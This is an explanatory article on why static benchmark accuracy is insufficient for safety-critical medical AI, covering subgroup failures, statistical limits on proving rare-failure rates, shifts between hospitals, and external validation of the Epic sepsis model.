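# Why benchmark accuracy is not enough for safety-critical medical AI, and what simulators and multi-fidelity validation add

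## What benchmark accuracy measures, and the proposal to test beyond it

Medical artificial intelligence is software that learns from data to do clinical work, such as outlining a tumour on a scan, answering a patient's question or proposing a drug dose. Developers mostly test it on static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with reference answers, scored the same way for every model. The usual result is accuracy, the share of cases the model got right. In *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging*, a review first posted in December 2025, Muneer, Zhang and colleagues called such testing "dangerously insufficient" for uses in which errors can injure people. They proposed that developers also look for failures, using corrupted images and realistic simulators, before the software is used on patients.

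### How 1,273 questions become one percentage

MedQA is a set of multiple-choice questions from the United States medical licensing examination. Its English version has 10,178 questions for training, 1,272 for development and 1,273 for testing. A typical question describes a patient and offers four answers, one of them marked correct in the answer key. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, October 2026) reports the accuracy of 28 model configurations on the whole test set, calculated as the number of correct answers divided by 1,273. GPT-6 Luna Decisions, a model that picks an option and attaches probabilities instead of writing text, answered 1,134 questions correctly, or 89.08%. GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest, at 96.86%, with 40 wrong answers.

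In calculating those figures, Freyer and colleagues counted refusals and cut-off replies as errors and kept 108 questions that may refer to a picture the models never received. Excluding those questions moved the best score only to 96.91%. Every question carries the same weight, regardless of how a wrong answer would affect a patient.

The equal weighting matters more when the errors are of different kinds. PneumoniaMNIST contains 5,856 chest X-rays of children, each labelled as pneumonia or normal, with 624 reserved for testing. It is part of *MedMNIST v2*, a collection that Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021) assembled for comparing methods. They shrank the images to 28 by 28 pixels and warned against clinical use, because images that small may not show the disease properly. Their baseline methods had accuracies between 0.854 and 0.946. At 0.946, a method classifies about 590 test images correctly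 and 34 incorrectly, but the score doesn't identify the 34. *Data-driven classification and explainable-AI in the field of lung imaging* gives the standard formulas, which are based on four counts: sick children the model flags (true positives, TP), healthy children it clears (true negatives, TN), healthy children it flags (false positives, FP) and sick children it clears (false negatives, FN).

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)
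- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of sick children the model finds
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of healthy children it clears

Suppose one model misses 34 children with pneumonia and raises no false alarms, while another flags 34 healthy children and misses no cases. Both have an accuracy of 94.6%, but few parents would consider them equally good.

A use is safety-critical when errors can do serious harm. Some errors usually do more harm than others. In pneumonia diagnosis, a false alarm may lead to another examination or a needless course of antibiotics, while a missed case leaves a sick child untreated. Some harm is also irreversible, as when a surgeon cuts along a wrong boundary. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that once any AI system can act through other tools, a small misreading can set off a process that nobody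 can reverse. They add that plausible errors may be more dangerous than obvious ones, because organisations rarely adopt a system that looks broken.

Whether staff catch an error depends partly on whether the model reports low confidence in its answer, and overall accuracy is a poor guide to that. Freyer and colleagues examined answers to which the decision models had assigned a probability of at least 0.90. For Solar Decide Flash, 96 of 752 such answers were wrong (12.77%). For Kev 4B, which had the lowest overall accuracy of all 28 configurations, 6 of 199 were wrong (3.02%). A hospital that accepted these answers without review would have had a higher error rate among them with Solar Decide Flash, even though it was the more accurate model overall.

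### Terms

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to build or test a model and the cases it receives in use. *Comparative analysis of supervised and self-supervised learning* reports that the PneumoniaMNIST images come from children aged one to five at a single medical centre in Guangzhou. A model built on them would face a shift if it were used on adults. A new scanner, different imaging settings or another hospital's workflow can also cause a shift, which is why *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* calls for external validation, meaning tests on data from places or times not used to build the model.

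A failure mode is a recognisable kind of error that recurs under particular conditions. Muneer and colleagues give the example of a model that infers pneumonia from a fever, a cough and a shadow on the chest image. The model then keeps that diagnosis even after leg swelling and a raised D-dimer (a blood marker of clotting) make a clot in the lung more likely.

Shortcut learning means reaching right answers through cues that go with the answer in the dataset but not reliably elsewhere. A model might, for example, identify pneumonia by recognising images from the portable machine used for the sickest patients. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) cites stress tests in which leading models still answered correctly after testers removed critical inputs. The answer choices in exam questions can also act as cues. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*,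 tested fourteen models with and without the choices, and mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with them to 50.9% without. Shortcut learning does not explain the whole drop, since doctors would also find it harder to recall a diagnosis than to recognise one. Memorised questions seem to explain less than one might fear. The strongest models could reconstruct about one question in four from its choices alone, but their accuracy held up on the others.

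A simulator is a program that generates inputs for a device or model and, where needed, responds to its outputs. One kind computes the CT image a scanner would produce of a digital body. Another raises or lowers a virtual patient's blood sugar after an AI system sets the insulin dose.

Fidelity is how closely a simulator reproduces the part of reality that matters for the test. A simulated CT scan with realistic noise and anatomy can have high fidelity for testing a lung nodule detector, even if the simulator doesn't model drug metabolism. Multi-fidelity validation combines simulators with different levels of realism, using many runs on rough simulators that need few resources and fewer runs on realistic ones that need more. An algorithm usually decides where to use the more realistic runs. Running every test on one highly realistic simulator is high-fidelity testing, but not multi-fidelity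 testing.

### The proposal

Muneer and colleagues review foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Section 4.3 borrows ideas from engineering fields where accidents can kill. It begins with safety constraints, which are rules that a model's output must never break. In their example, a model outlines a tumour, and the outline must never cross into a critical structure such as the optic nerve, which carries signals from the eye to the brain.

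A computer can check a rule of this kind. Let T(x) be the set of voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that the model labels as tumour on scan x, and N(x) the set of voxels in the optic nerve. The rule holds for that scan if the two sets share no voxels. Formal verification is an attempt to prove that the rule holds for every scan in a stated range. Falsification is a search for a scan on which it fails. One counterexample disproves the rule, but finding none does not prove it, because the search may have missed one.

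A high average score does not rule out a dangerous error. Suppose a tumour fills 10,000 voxels and the model also marks 10,000, of which 9,900 are tumour and 100 lie in a nearby nerve. The Dice score, the usual measure of overlap, is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes. Here it is 19,800 / 20,000, or 0.99, which is close to perfect even though the model's outline extends into the nerve.

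The example needs more than the review supplies. A model that never marks any tumour satisfies the constraint on every scan, so the constraint is useless without an accuracy requirement. Some tumours grow in the optic nerve itself, and a correct outline of one would violate it, so the constraint must specify which patients it covers. Checking it also requires knowing where the nerve is. On a real scan, that means relying on an expert's drawing, which includes the expert's errors. In a simulated body, the position is known exactly, which is one practical reason to use simulators.

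Besides constraints and falsification, Muneer and colleagues call for "multi-fidelity validation" and adversarial testing, in which testers challenge a model with corrupted data and in realistic simulators. They do not say which levels of simulator they mean or how testers should combine the results. They want regulators to base certification on formal verification and stress tests as well as clinical trials. After a model's release, hospitals would run "AI-Vigilance" systems modelled on the monitoring of drugs for side effects. Current practice is some way from this. In a survey they cite, only 16% of hospitals had system-wide policies for governing AI.

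The passage argues for this programme but does not test it. In the review's own evaluation, two reviewers scored 15 foundation models from 0 to 10 against a checklist, and a third settled their disagreements. Several models did well on benchmark-oriented criteria, but there were large gaps in calibration (whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right), accountability and bias assessment. These scores give some support to the complaint about benchmarks, but they are not evidence that simulators or falsification would find the failures that benchmarks miss.

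### The case for benchmarks and the case against

Benchmarks became standard because they are cheap and, at least for some models, repeatable. At the prices Freyer and colleagues recorded, running the least expensive text-writing model on the whole MedQA test would cost about seven US cents, and no patients took part. Four of the 13 decision models chose the same option across three runs on every validly answered question, while the least consistent did so on 92.3%.

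The strongest argument for benchmark accuracy is probably that it makes models comparable. Because every model faced the same questions, Freyer and colleagues could statistically distinguish 243 of 273 pairs of models, but not the other 30. Fixed test sets also allow comparison across years. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) compares a new model with an older baseline on the MedMNIST tests. The new model is better on skin lesions (0.780 against 0.735) and worse on colon tissue (0.889 against 0.907). This comparison would not be possible if each team had collected its own images. A poor score is also useful, because there is little reason to trust a model with real cases if it cannot answer examination questions.

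The objections published in 2026 mostly concern what this format leaves out. In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026) say that benchmarks have sped up progress on bounded tasks but consist of a fixed input, a single response and a reference answer. In clinical care, each step depends on earlier ones. When a patient arrives at an emergency department with abdominal pain, the history guides the blood tests, which guide the imaging and treatment. A score for the final answer would not change if a model named the right disease but ordered an invasive test without good reason or failed to check for a contraindication to the treatment. The researchers want evaluators to judge whether each action was sensible at that point, whether it was safe, and whether it wasted resources. Since several courses of action may be acceptable, they would replace the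 single right answer with a range of acceptable practice.

Bielick and colleagues object that a fixed test set does not reflect changes in guidelines, diseases and patient populations, or include the team and workflow around the model. They report that only 5% of 519 studies of language models in healthcare used real patient data. They recommend evaluating each system where it will be used, which many hospitals do not do. Of 2,425 US hospitals with predictive models, 61% checked accuracy locally and 44% checked for bias. They concede that local testing requires money and expertise that small and rural hospitals often lack. A single hospital may never see enough cases of a rare condition to test a model on it, and a large fixed test set can also contain too few examples of rare failures.

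Both papers are perspectives, and neither reports a new experiment. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues want better benchmarks, partly built from simulated clinical encounters, whereas Bielick and colleagues doubt that any general test can replace a local one. Simulators address the objection about process well, because a simulated patient can react to each step. They address the objection about context less well, because their builders choose the patients and the workflow, and these may resemble a given hospital no more closely than MedQA does.

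Several other kinds of test fall between a benchmark and ordinary use. A corruption test degrades an input, such as an image, in a known way and by a known amount. A perturbation test alters the wording, format or content of a case and checks whether the answer changes as it should. In a silent trial, a hospital runs a model on live patient data but hides the output from the care team.

| Kind of evidence | What it varies | What it holds fixed |
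|---|---|---|
| Static benchmark | The model | Cases, reference answers and scoring |
| External validation | Hospital, scanner, patients or period | The model and its task |
| Corruption test | Type and amount of damage to the input | The patient and the correct answer |
| Perturbation test | Wording, format or content of a case | The rest of the case |
| Simulator test | Simulated patients, devices and their responses | The assumptions in the simulator |
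| Falsification | Inputs or events, chosen by a search | The safety rule and the range searched |
| Silent trial | Live patients, as they arrive | Care, since staff do not see the output |
| Randomised trial | Whether care includes the AI system | The mix of patients in each group, on average |
| Monitoring after release | Patients, staff and equipment, as they change | The definition of a reportable failure |

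## What a fixed test set can and cannot prove about rare failures

A static benchmark is a sample of cases, so a model's score on it estimates how often the model will be right on cases of the same kinds, in the same proportions.

### Accuracy as a weighted average

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write a model's error as a sum over every possible input x:

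- Error = Σ O(x) × (1 if the model is wrong on x, 0 if it is right)

O(x) is the probability that input x occurs in use. The sum equals the probability of failure on demand, a reliability measure in IEC 61508, an engineering standard for safety-related electronics. A test set gives a fair estimate of this probability only if its cases are a random sample of those the model will receive in use.

It is often more practical to add up groups of patients than single inputs. If group g makes up a share w(g) of the cases, and the model is right on a fraction a(g) of that group, then:

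- Accuracy = Σ w(g) × a(g)

Suppose a test set has 10,000 cases, 100 of them from patients with an unusual form of a disease, and the model is right on 96% of cases in every group. An update then lowers its accuracy on the unusual form to 40%, so it makes 60 errors in that group instead of 4. Total accuracy falls by only 0.56 points, from 96.00% to 95.44%, because the group is 1% of the test set. On a test set the size of MedQA's, the margin of sampling error around 96% is about 1.1 points either way, so a drop of 0.56 points would look like noise.

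The same model can also do much worse in one hospital than in another because the weights differ. If the unusual form accounts for 20% of a specialist clinic's patients, accuracy there is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 96% = 84.8%.

### How many cases it takes to rule out a rare failure

Suppose a model fails on a share p of cases and a tester draws n cases independently. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. To get an upper bound on p, the tester finds the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

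- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

If a model has no failures in n test cases, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 cases without a failure, the bound is about 1%. This means that a model with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in at least 95% of such tests, not that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 cases without a failure. If one failure occurs, the 3 becomes 4.74 and the test needs about 474,000 cases.

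Few medical test sets are that large. ChestX-ray14, a public collection of chest X-rays, has 112,120 images. Even if a model made no errors on them, the bound would be about 1 in 37,000. But the images come from only 30,805 patients, and two X-rays of the same person are not independent cases. With one image per patient, the bound would be about 1 in 10,000.

The rule also assumes that the reference answers are correct. If one label in 1,000 were wrong, a perfect model would appear to fail 300 times in 300,000 cases, and experts would have to review each one. The rule also assumes that the system tested is the one people will use, which is doubtful for chatbots. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.3 Instant on 401 questions about bias and safety, asking each question three times in each of four settings. The three answers disagreed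 on up to 21% of questions, and turning on web search lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. The questions were not medical, but a clean result from a single run without web search would be weak evidence about any chatbot that patients use with web search on.

*Driving to Safety* (Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, RAND, 2016) makes the parallel calculation for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release and called for other methods, including simulation.

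Medical targets are often less extreme. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 cases without a failure, which a large hospital could collect. It is harder to show this for a small group. If the group makes up 1% of patients, finding 3,000 cases means going through about 300,000 patients, unless testers deliberately recruit from that group. Such recruitment works well for groups that testers already know about. Simulators can also generate rare cases on demand, and some estimators combine fast and slow simulators so that fewer slow runs are needed.

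### Errors that differ in harm

The error formula counts every mistake as 1, so a model with higher overall accuracy can miss more cases of a dangerous condition. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) tested five small open models on 6,048 yes-or-no questions about ChestX-ray14 images. The questions covered seven findings, and the correct answer was "yes" for exactly half of the questions. MedGemma had the highest accuracy, 69.8%, and Lingshu came second with 62.0%. But MedGemma detected only 38% of the cases of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which can kill within hours if untreated. Lingshu detected 67%.

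They repeated the pneumothorax test on a second dataset, in which radiologists had outlined each collapsed lung. Lingshu detected 86.1% of cases and raised false alarms on 25.0% of images without a pneumothorax. MedGemma detected 47.0%, with false alarms on 4.9%. If those rates held among 10,000 patients of whom 100 had a pneumothorax, Lingshu would detect about 86 of the 100 and raise about 2,475 false alarms, while MedGemma would detect about 47 and raise about 485.

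| | MedGemma | Lingshu | A model that always answers "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothoraces found | 47 | 86 | 0 |
| Pneumothoraces missed | 53 | 14 | 100 |
| False alarms | 485 | 2,475 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 94.6% | 75.1% | 99.0% |

The useless model ranks first by accuracy and Lingshu ranks last. A ranking by harm depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. Lingshu finds 39 more collapsed lungs than MedGemma but raises 1,990 more false alarms, about 51 for each extra case found. If missing a collapsed lung does more harm than 51 false alarms, Lingshu is the better of the two. That could well be true where a false alarm only means that a radiologist looks at the image again. It is much less likely where a false alarm might lead staff to put a tube into a healthy chest.

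Two models in the study, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, detected none of the 432 pneumothoraces in ChestX-ray14 and wrote fluent explanations of why the lungs were normal. This is less surprising than the study's title suggests, because their overall accuracies were 53.4% and 51.8%, and guessing would give 50%. Their average scores were already good reason to reject them. The reversal between MedGemma and Lingshu is better evidence that an average can mislead, because a buyer might reasonably have chosen MedGemma on its score. Larger models did not reliably solve the problem. A version of Qwen2.5-VL with ten times as many parameters detected 19 of the 432, while a larger MedGemma improved from 38% to 57%.

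### Subgroups that nobody labelled

Kale and Bajwa could count missed pneumothoraces because the dataset has a label for them. Many medical labels cover several kinds of case that look different and carry different risks. "Lung cancer", for instance, includes both solid and partly solid tumours. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use the term hidden stratification for unrecognised subsets of this kind. A model may do badly on one of them without anyone noticing, because there is no label for scoring it separately.

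Their best-known experiment used an existing model built on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not. The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

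About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set were in patients who already had a chest drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected performance on treated patients, who needed the model least. The model had apparently learned to recognise the drain, an example of shortcut learning, and it did worst on untreated patients, whom a missed diagnosis could kill.

Hidden stratification can occur without a shortcut. In a second experiment, the researchers examined a hip fracture detection model with an AUC of 0.994. It found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 that the radiologist classed as subtle. The difference was statistically significant, but it rests on about four missed subtle fractures. Doctors would plausibly want help with these fractures in particular, since the obvious ones are easy to see.

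Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried several ways of finding such subsets. Experts can list and label the subtypes in advance, but they will miss any they don't think of. They can also review a model's errors, as the radiologist did, but may overlook a pattern that occurs only a few times. Another option is a clustering algorithm that groups images the model represents in similar ways. This worked well on the pneumothorax images, where 84% of the images in a low-error cluster had drains, compared with 17% in a high-error cluster. It failed to separate the known subtypes on X-rays of bones and joints.

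Later work has found more groups of patients on whom models perform worse, and more reasons these groups are hard to detect. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) divides patients by how likely each finding was before the X-ray, estimated from clinical context. For atelectasis (partial collapse of lung tissue), the AUC was 0.831 in the quarter of patients with the lowest prior probability and 0.738 in the quarter with the highest. The AUC fell similarly for fluid around the lungs and fluid in the lungs, but did not differ significantly for pneumonia or pneumothorax. For the three conditions where it fell, the model was less able to distinguish patients with the condition from those without it when a doctor already had reason to suspect it.

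That study had information about each patient. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that important failures do not always follow the categories developers have on record, such as age or sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that some failures depend on properties of the image signal that hospitals never log. It also suggests that clustering may miss such failures, because training encourages a network to discard variation that seems irrelevant to the diagnosis, and its internal representation may then lack the property that would separate the failures.

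### Equal scores, different models

Even if every subgroup in a test set is labelled, two models can get the same score on it and still behave quite differently on new kinds of data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this can happen when a developer trains the same network twice on the same data and changes only the random seed, which sets some of the network's starting values. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data.

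This problem differs from that of the chest drains, where using the drain as a cue raised the test score, so training favoured models that used it. In an underspecified process, a model that relies on a poor cue scores the same as one that relies on the disease itself, and chance partly determines which one the developer gets.

In one of their medical experiments, the researchers built ten models to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The models differed only in the random seed used in the last stage of training. The researchers tested them on 3,712 images from familiar cameras and 287 from a type of camera absent from the training data. AUC varied more between models on the new camera, and a test that allowed for the smaller number of images suggested that chance was an unlikely explanation (p = 0.007). Two of the models were almost identical in how well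 their stated confidence matched actual results on the four familiar cameras, but they differed markedly on the new one, so a buyer could not have chosen between them by testing on the familiar cameras alone.

Another experiment used hospital records from 703,782 US veterans to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. Fifteen models scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on the ordinary test data, where a higher score means finding more true cases with fewer false alarms. The researchers then tested whether the models relied on the patients' physiology or on hospital routine, since staff order extra tests at unusual hours for patients who worry them. They moved all events in the test records to a different time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to kidney injury. Performance fell, and the gaps between models widened. Two models that differed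 only in their random seed mostly changed their decisions for different patients or at different times.

The alterations were artificial, and the researchers acknowledge that neither changed only information about hospital routine, because kidney function varies over the day and the removed tests contain some information about the patient. The experiment therefore shows that the models had learned different things, but not how much worse any of them would do in another hospital. In a preliminary result, a model trained without the time stamps did just as well on the ordinary test, so removing a doubtful cue need not reduce accuracy.

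Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found much more variation with a real change of hospital. They trained many models to detect breast cancer that had spread, using microscope images from several hospitals, and tested them on images from a hospital not used in training. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. Averaging each type of model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, so random seeds were not the whole cause. Differences between hospitals in staining and imaging probably affected some types of model more than others.

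Stress test results apply only to the particular trained model tested. D'Amour and colleagues advise against generalizing them to a network design or a training method. A developer who retrains a model on newer data should therefore repeat the stress tests, even if the benchmark score has not changed.

### Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy elsewhere?

The cancer images were an exception in the study by Miller and colleagues. Its main finding is good news for benchmarks, and probably the best reason to think that the problems above are less serious than they look. The team evaluated more than 3,000 models on pairs of datasets, one familiar and one shifted. In most pairs, the models with higher accuracy on familiar data also had higher accuracy on shifted data, and the relationship was close to a straight line:

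- Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The numbers a and b depend on the pair of datasets but not on the model. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation between models on a rebuilt version of a standard set of everyday photographs, and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. Large neural networks and much older methods fell on the same lines. Where this linear relationship holds, the model with the best benchmark score will also be the best on a hospital's own data, so the hospital can choose by benchmark score.

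Even with a perfect line, every model's accuracy can fall sharply, so a hospital can't use the line to judge whether the best model is good enough. Outside researchers found that the Epic sepsis model, a widely used tool that warns of life-threatening reactions to infection, performed worse on data other than the developer's own.

Miller and colleagues also proved that a line appears in a simple mathematical setting, provided the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the models have learned. Shortcuts seem likely to break that condition. If models have learned to look for chest drains and the new hospital's patients have none, the shift removes the cue the models rely on.

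Later studies support that suspicion. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that when the data contain misleading cues, the relationship between the two accuracies bends into a moon shape. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes an experiment with handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the digit. The line held when the training labels were correct, but broke down when some labels were wrong and the models had memorised them. Wrong labels are common enough in medicine to make this a real concern. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the line is so common because most shifted test sets leave the misleading cues in place.

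The most relevant medical evidence comes from Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They trained 1,800 models to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones, using four collections, and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the fifth collection had a correlation of 0.86, as Miller and colleagues would have predicted. They then used an algorithm to search for a subset of the test images on which the correlation was as negative as possible, and found one with 55,000 images, or 77% of the total. The correlation there was −0.60, meaning that models with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy on those images.

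A relationship can be negative on most of the images and strongly positive overall because overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracy on each group. Suppose a stronger model is 1 point worse than a weaker one on 77% of the images and 10 points better on the other 23%. Its overall accuracy is higher by 0.23 × 10 − 0.77 × 1 = 1.53 points. A correlation of −0.60 gives the direction and consistency of the relationship, but not the size of the loss on the larger group, which could be small.

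The researchers took several precautions against the obvious objection that they went looking for images that would give this result. They calculated the final correlations on models that had not been used to choose the images, and the pattern persisted, though with a different strength, when those models had a different kind of architecture. Random subsets still showed the positive relationship. The images that models most often got wrong showed almost no relationship, so the chosen subset was not just a collection of hard or mislabelled cases. It also differed from the full set in recognisable ways, with a higher proportion of patients who had certain conditions of the lung's lining.

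The reversal did not appear in general vision-language models with no training specific to the task, which still showed a correlation of 0.94 on the selected chest X-rays. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign of robustness, because both sets of images may have been new to those models, or both may have been in their training data.

Some accounts of the work overstate its findings. In MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". Those percentages are the sizes, across the study's datasets, of the subsets with a negative correlation, where models that did better on average tended to do worse. The best average model was not necessarily the worst on those subsets. The finding is still a serious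 problem for anyone choosing a model by its average, because a hospital has no simple way of knowing beforehand which of its patients belong to such a subset.

Model rankings may be more reliable for a single diagnosis than for overall accuracy. In Kale and Bajwa's tests, Lingshu detected more pneumothoraces than MedGemma on both datasets, 67% versus 38% on the first and 86% versus 47% on the second. Someone choosing by overall accuracy on the first dataset would have picked MedGemma, the worse model for this task. Two models are limited evidence, but the result suggests that separate scores for each diagnosis are worth publishing.

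*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes a way for a hospital to check whether the line holds for its own patients without paying experts to label their scans. The hospital runs several models on its unlabelled images and records how often each pair gives the same answer. If agreement on the new images rises in a straight line with agreement on familiar ones, accuracy should follow the same line, and the hospital can estimate it. However, *Accuracy on the Curve* reports that agreement stops tracking accuracy when there are misleading cues, which is when the hospital most needs a warning. *ODP Bench* (2025) compares methods for predicting accuracy on shifted data. Most did well on artificially corrupted images but generally failed on natural shifts, so a hospital still has to label some of its own patients' scans to know how a model performs on them.

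## Failures found after medical AI was put into use

Many hospitals start using a model before anyone has checked it on patients like theirs. Researchers who checked afterwards have sometimes found that the model performed much worse than its developer reported. Other models were accurate but did not fit the way a clinic worked.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages organs, and one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early treatment improves the chance of survival. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals use, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

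In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, a hospital system whose data Epic had not used to build it. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays, and the model's AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which about 12% involved sepsis, and missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Alerts are most useful when staff have not yet acted, but the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

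University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives Singh's explanation for the drop in AUC. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict cases that clinicians had already recognised. Epic and Singh defined sepsis differently, so Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong. The drop therefore reflects a change in the reference answers as well as in the hospital.

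Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much the model depended on clinicians' suspicions in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. For each stay, they took the model's highest score up to a cut-off time, then repeated this with earlier cut-offs. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, all of which suggest that staff already suspected sepsis.

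| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff ordered tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. The last row matters most in practice because in 85% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered tests or treatment before the patient met the definition. The likely cause of the fall is label leakage, where information about the answer gets into the model's inputs. The first version used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's order could raise the score. Some of the fall may instead have occurred because the model had less information about each patient at the earlier cut-offs.

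Epic disputed the practical importance of the result. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and published on its benefits for patients. A model with a low AUC could still help patients if its alerts prompt staff to recheck people they would otherwise have overlooked. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

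Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, using a different type of model that hospitals can adjust with their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. When the researchers counted only scores given before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUC fell only slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90. Epic therefore seems to have largely fixed the earlier fault.

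The improved model still needs local testing. Michigan had to send alerts at a score of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could use a threshold of 37. Michigan would have missed more cases if it had copied Emory's threshold. Even with locally set thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Epic also advises against relying on scores from the first hour if a blood count is not yet available, and this rule excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases from the analysis. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if staff ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it left out cases that clinicians never treated.

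The way researchers count predictions can also change how well the second version appears to perform. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) examined 31,951 stays in the Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston, where the model ran with its scores hidden from staff. They first used the common method of counting one score per stay. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else, the highest score of the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86, with about six false alerts for each true one.

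They then judged each hour's score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. The first method ignores false alarms that come long before a patient develops sepsis. It also gives better results because patients without sepsis had short stays, a median of 4.7 hours against 6.8 days for those with sepsis, which left less time for a false alarm. The hour-by-hour method is closer to what a nurse experiences. Its result at Tufts was worse than the hour-by-hour results from the four health systems, perhaps because Tufts had not adjusted the model to its own patients.

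An external validation before release would probably have exposed the first version's weakness, provided the testers used a clinical definition of sepsis and ignored scores given after treatment began. This is a fairly safe inference, because Kamran and colleagues needed only stored records. Testers might also have found the weakness with a perturbation test, by deleting the antibiotic orders from a record and checking whether the score fell sharply. A larger test set with the same billing labels would not have helped. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, describe a similar error in an algorithm that used past healthcare spending as a measure of need, and so underestimated how ill Black patients were.

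### Eye screening in Thai clinics

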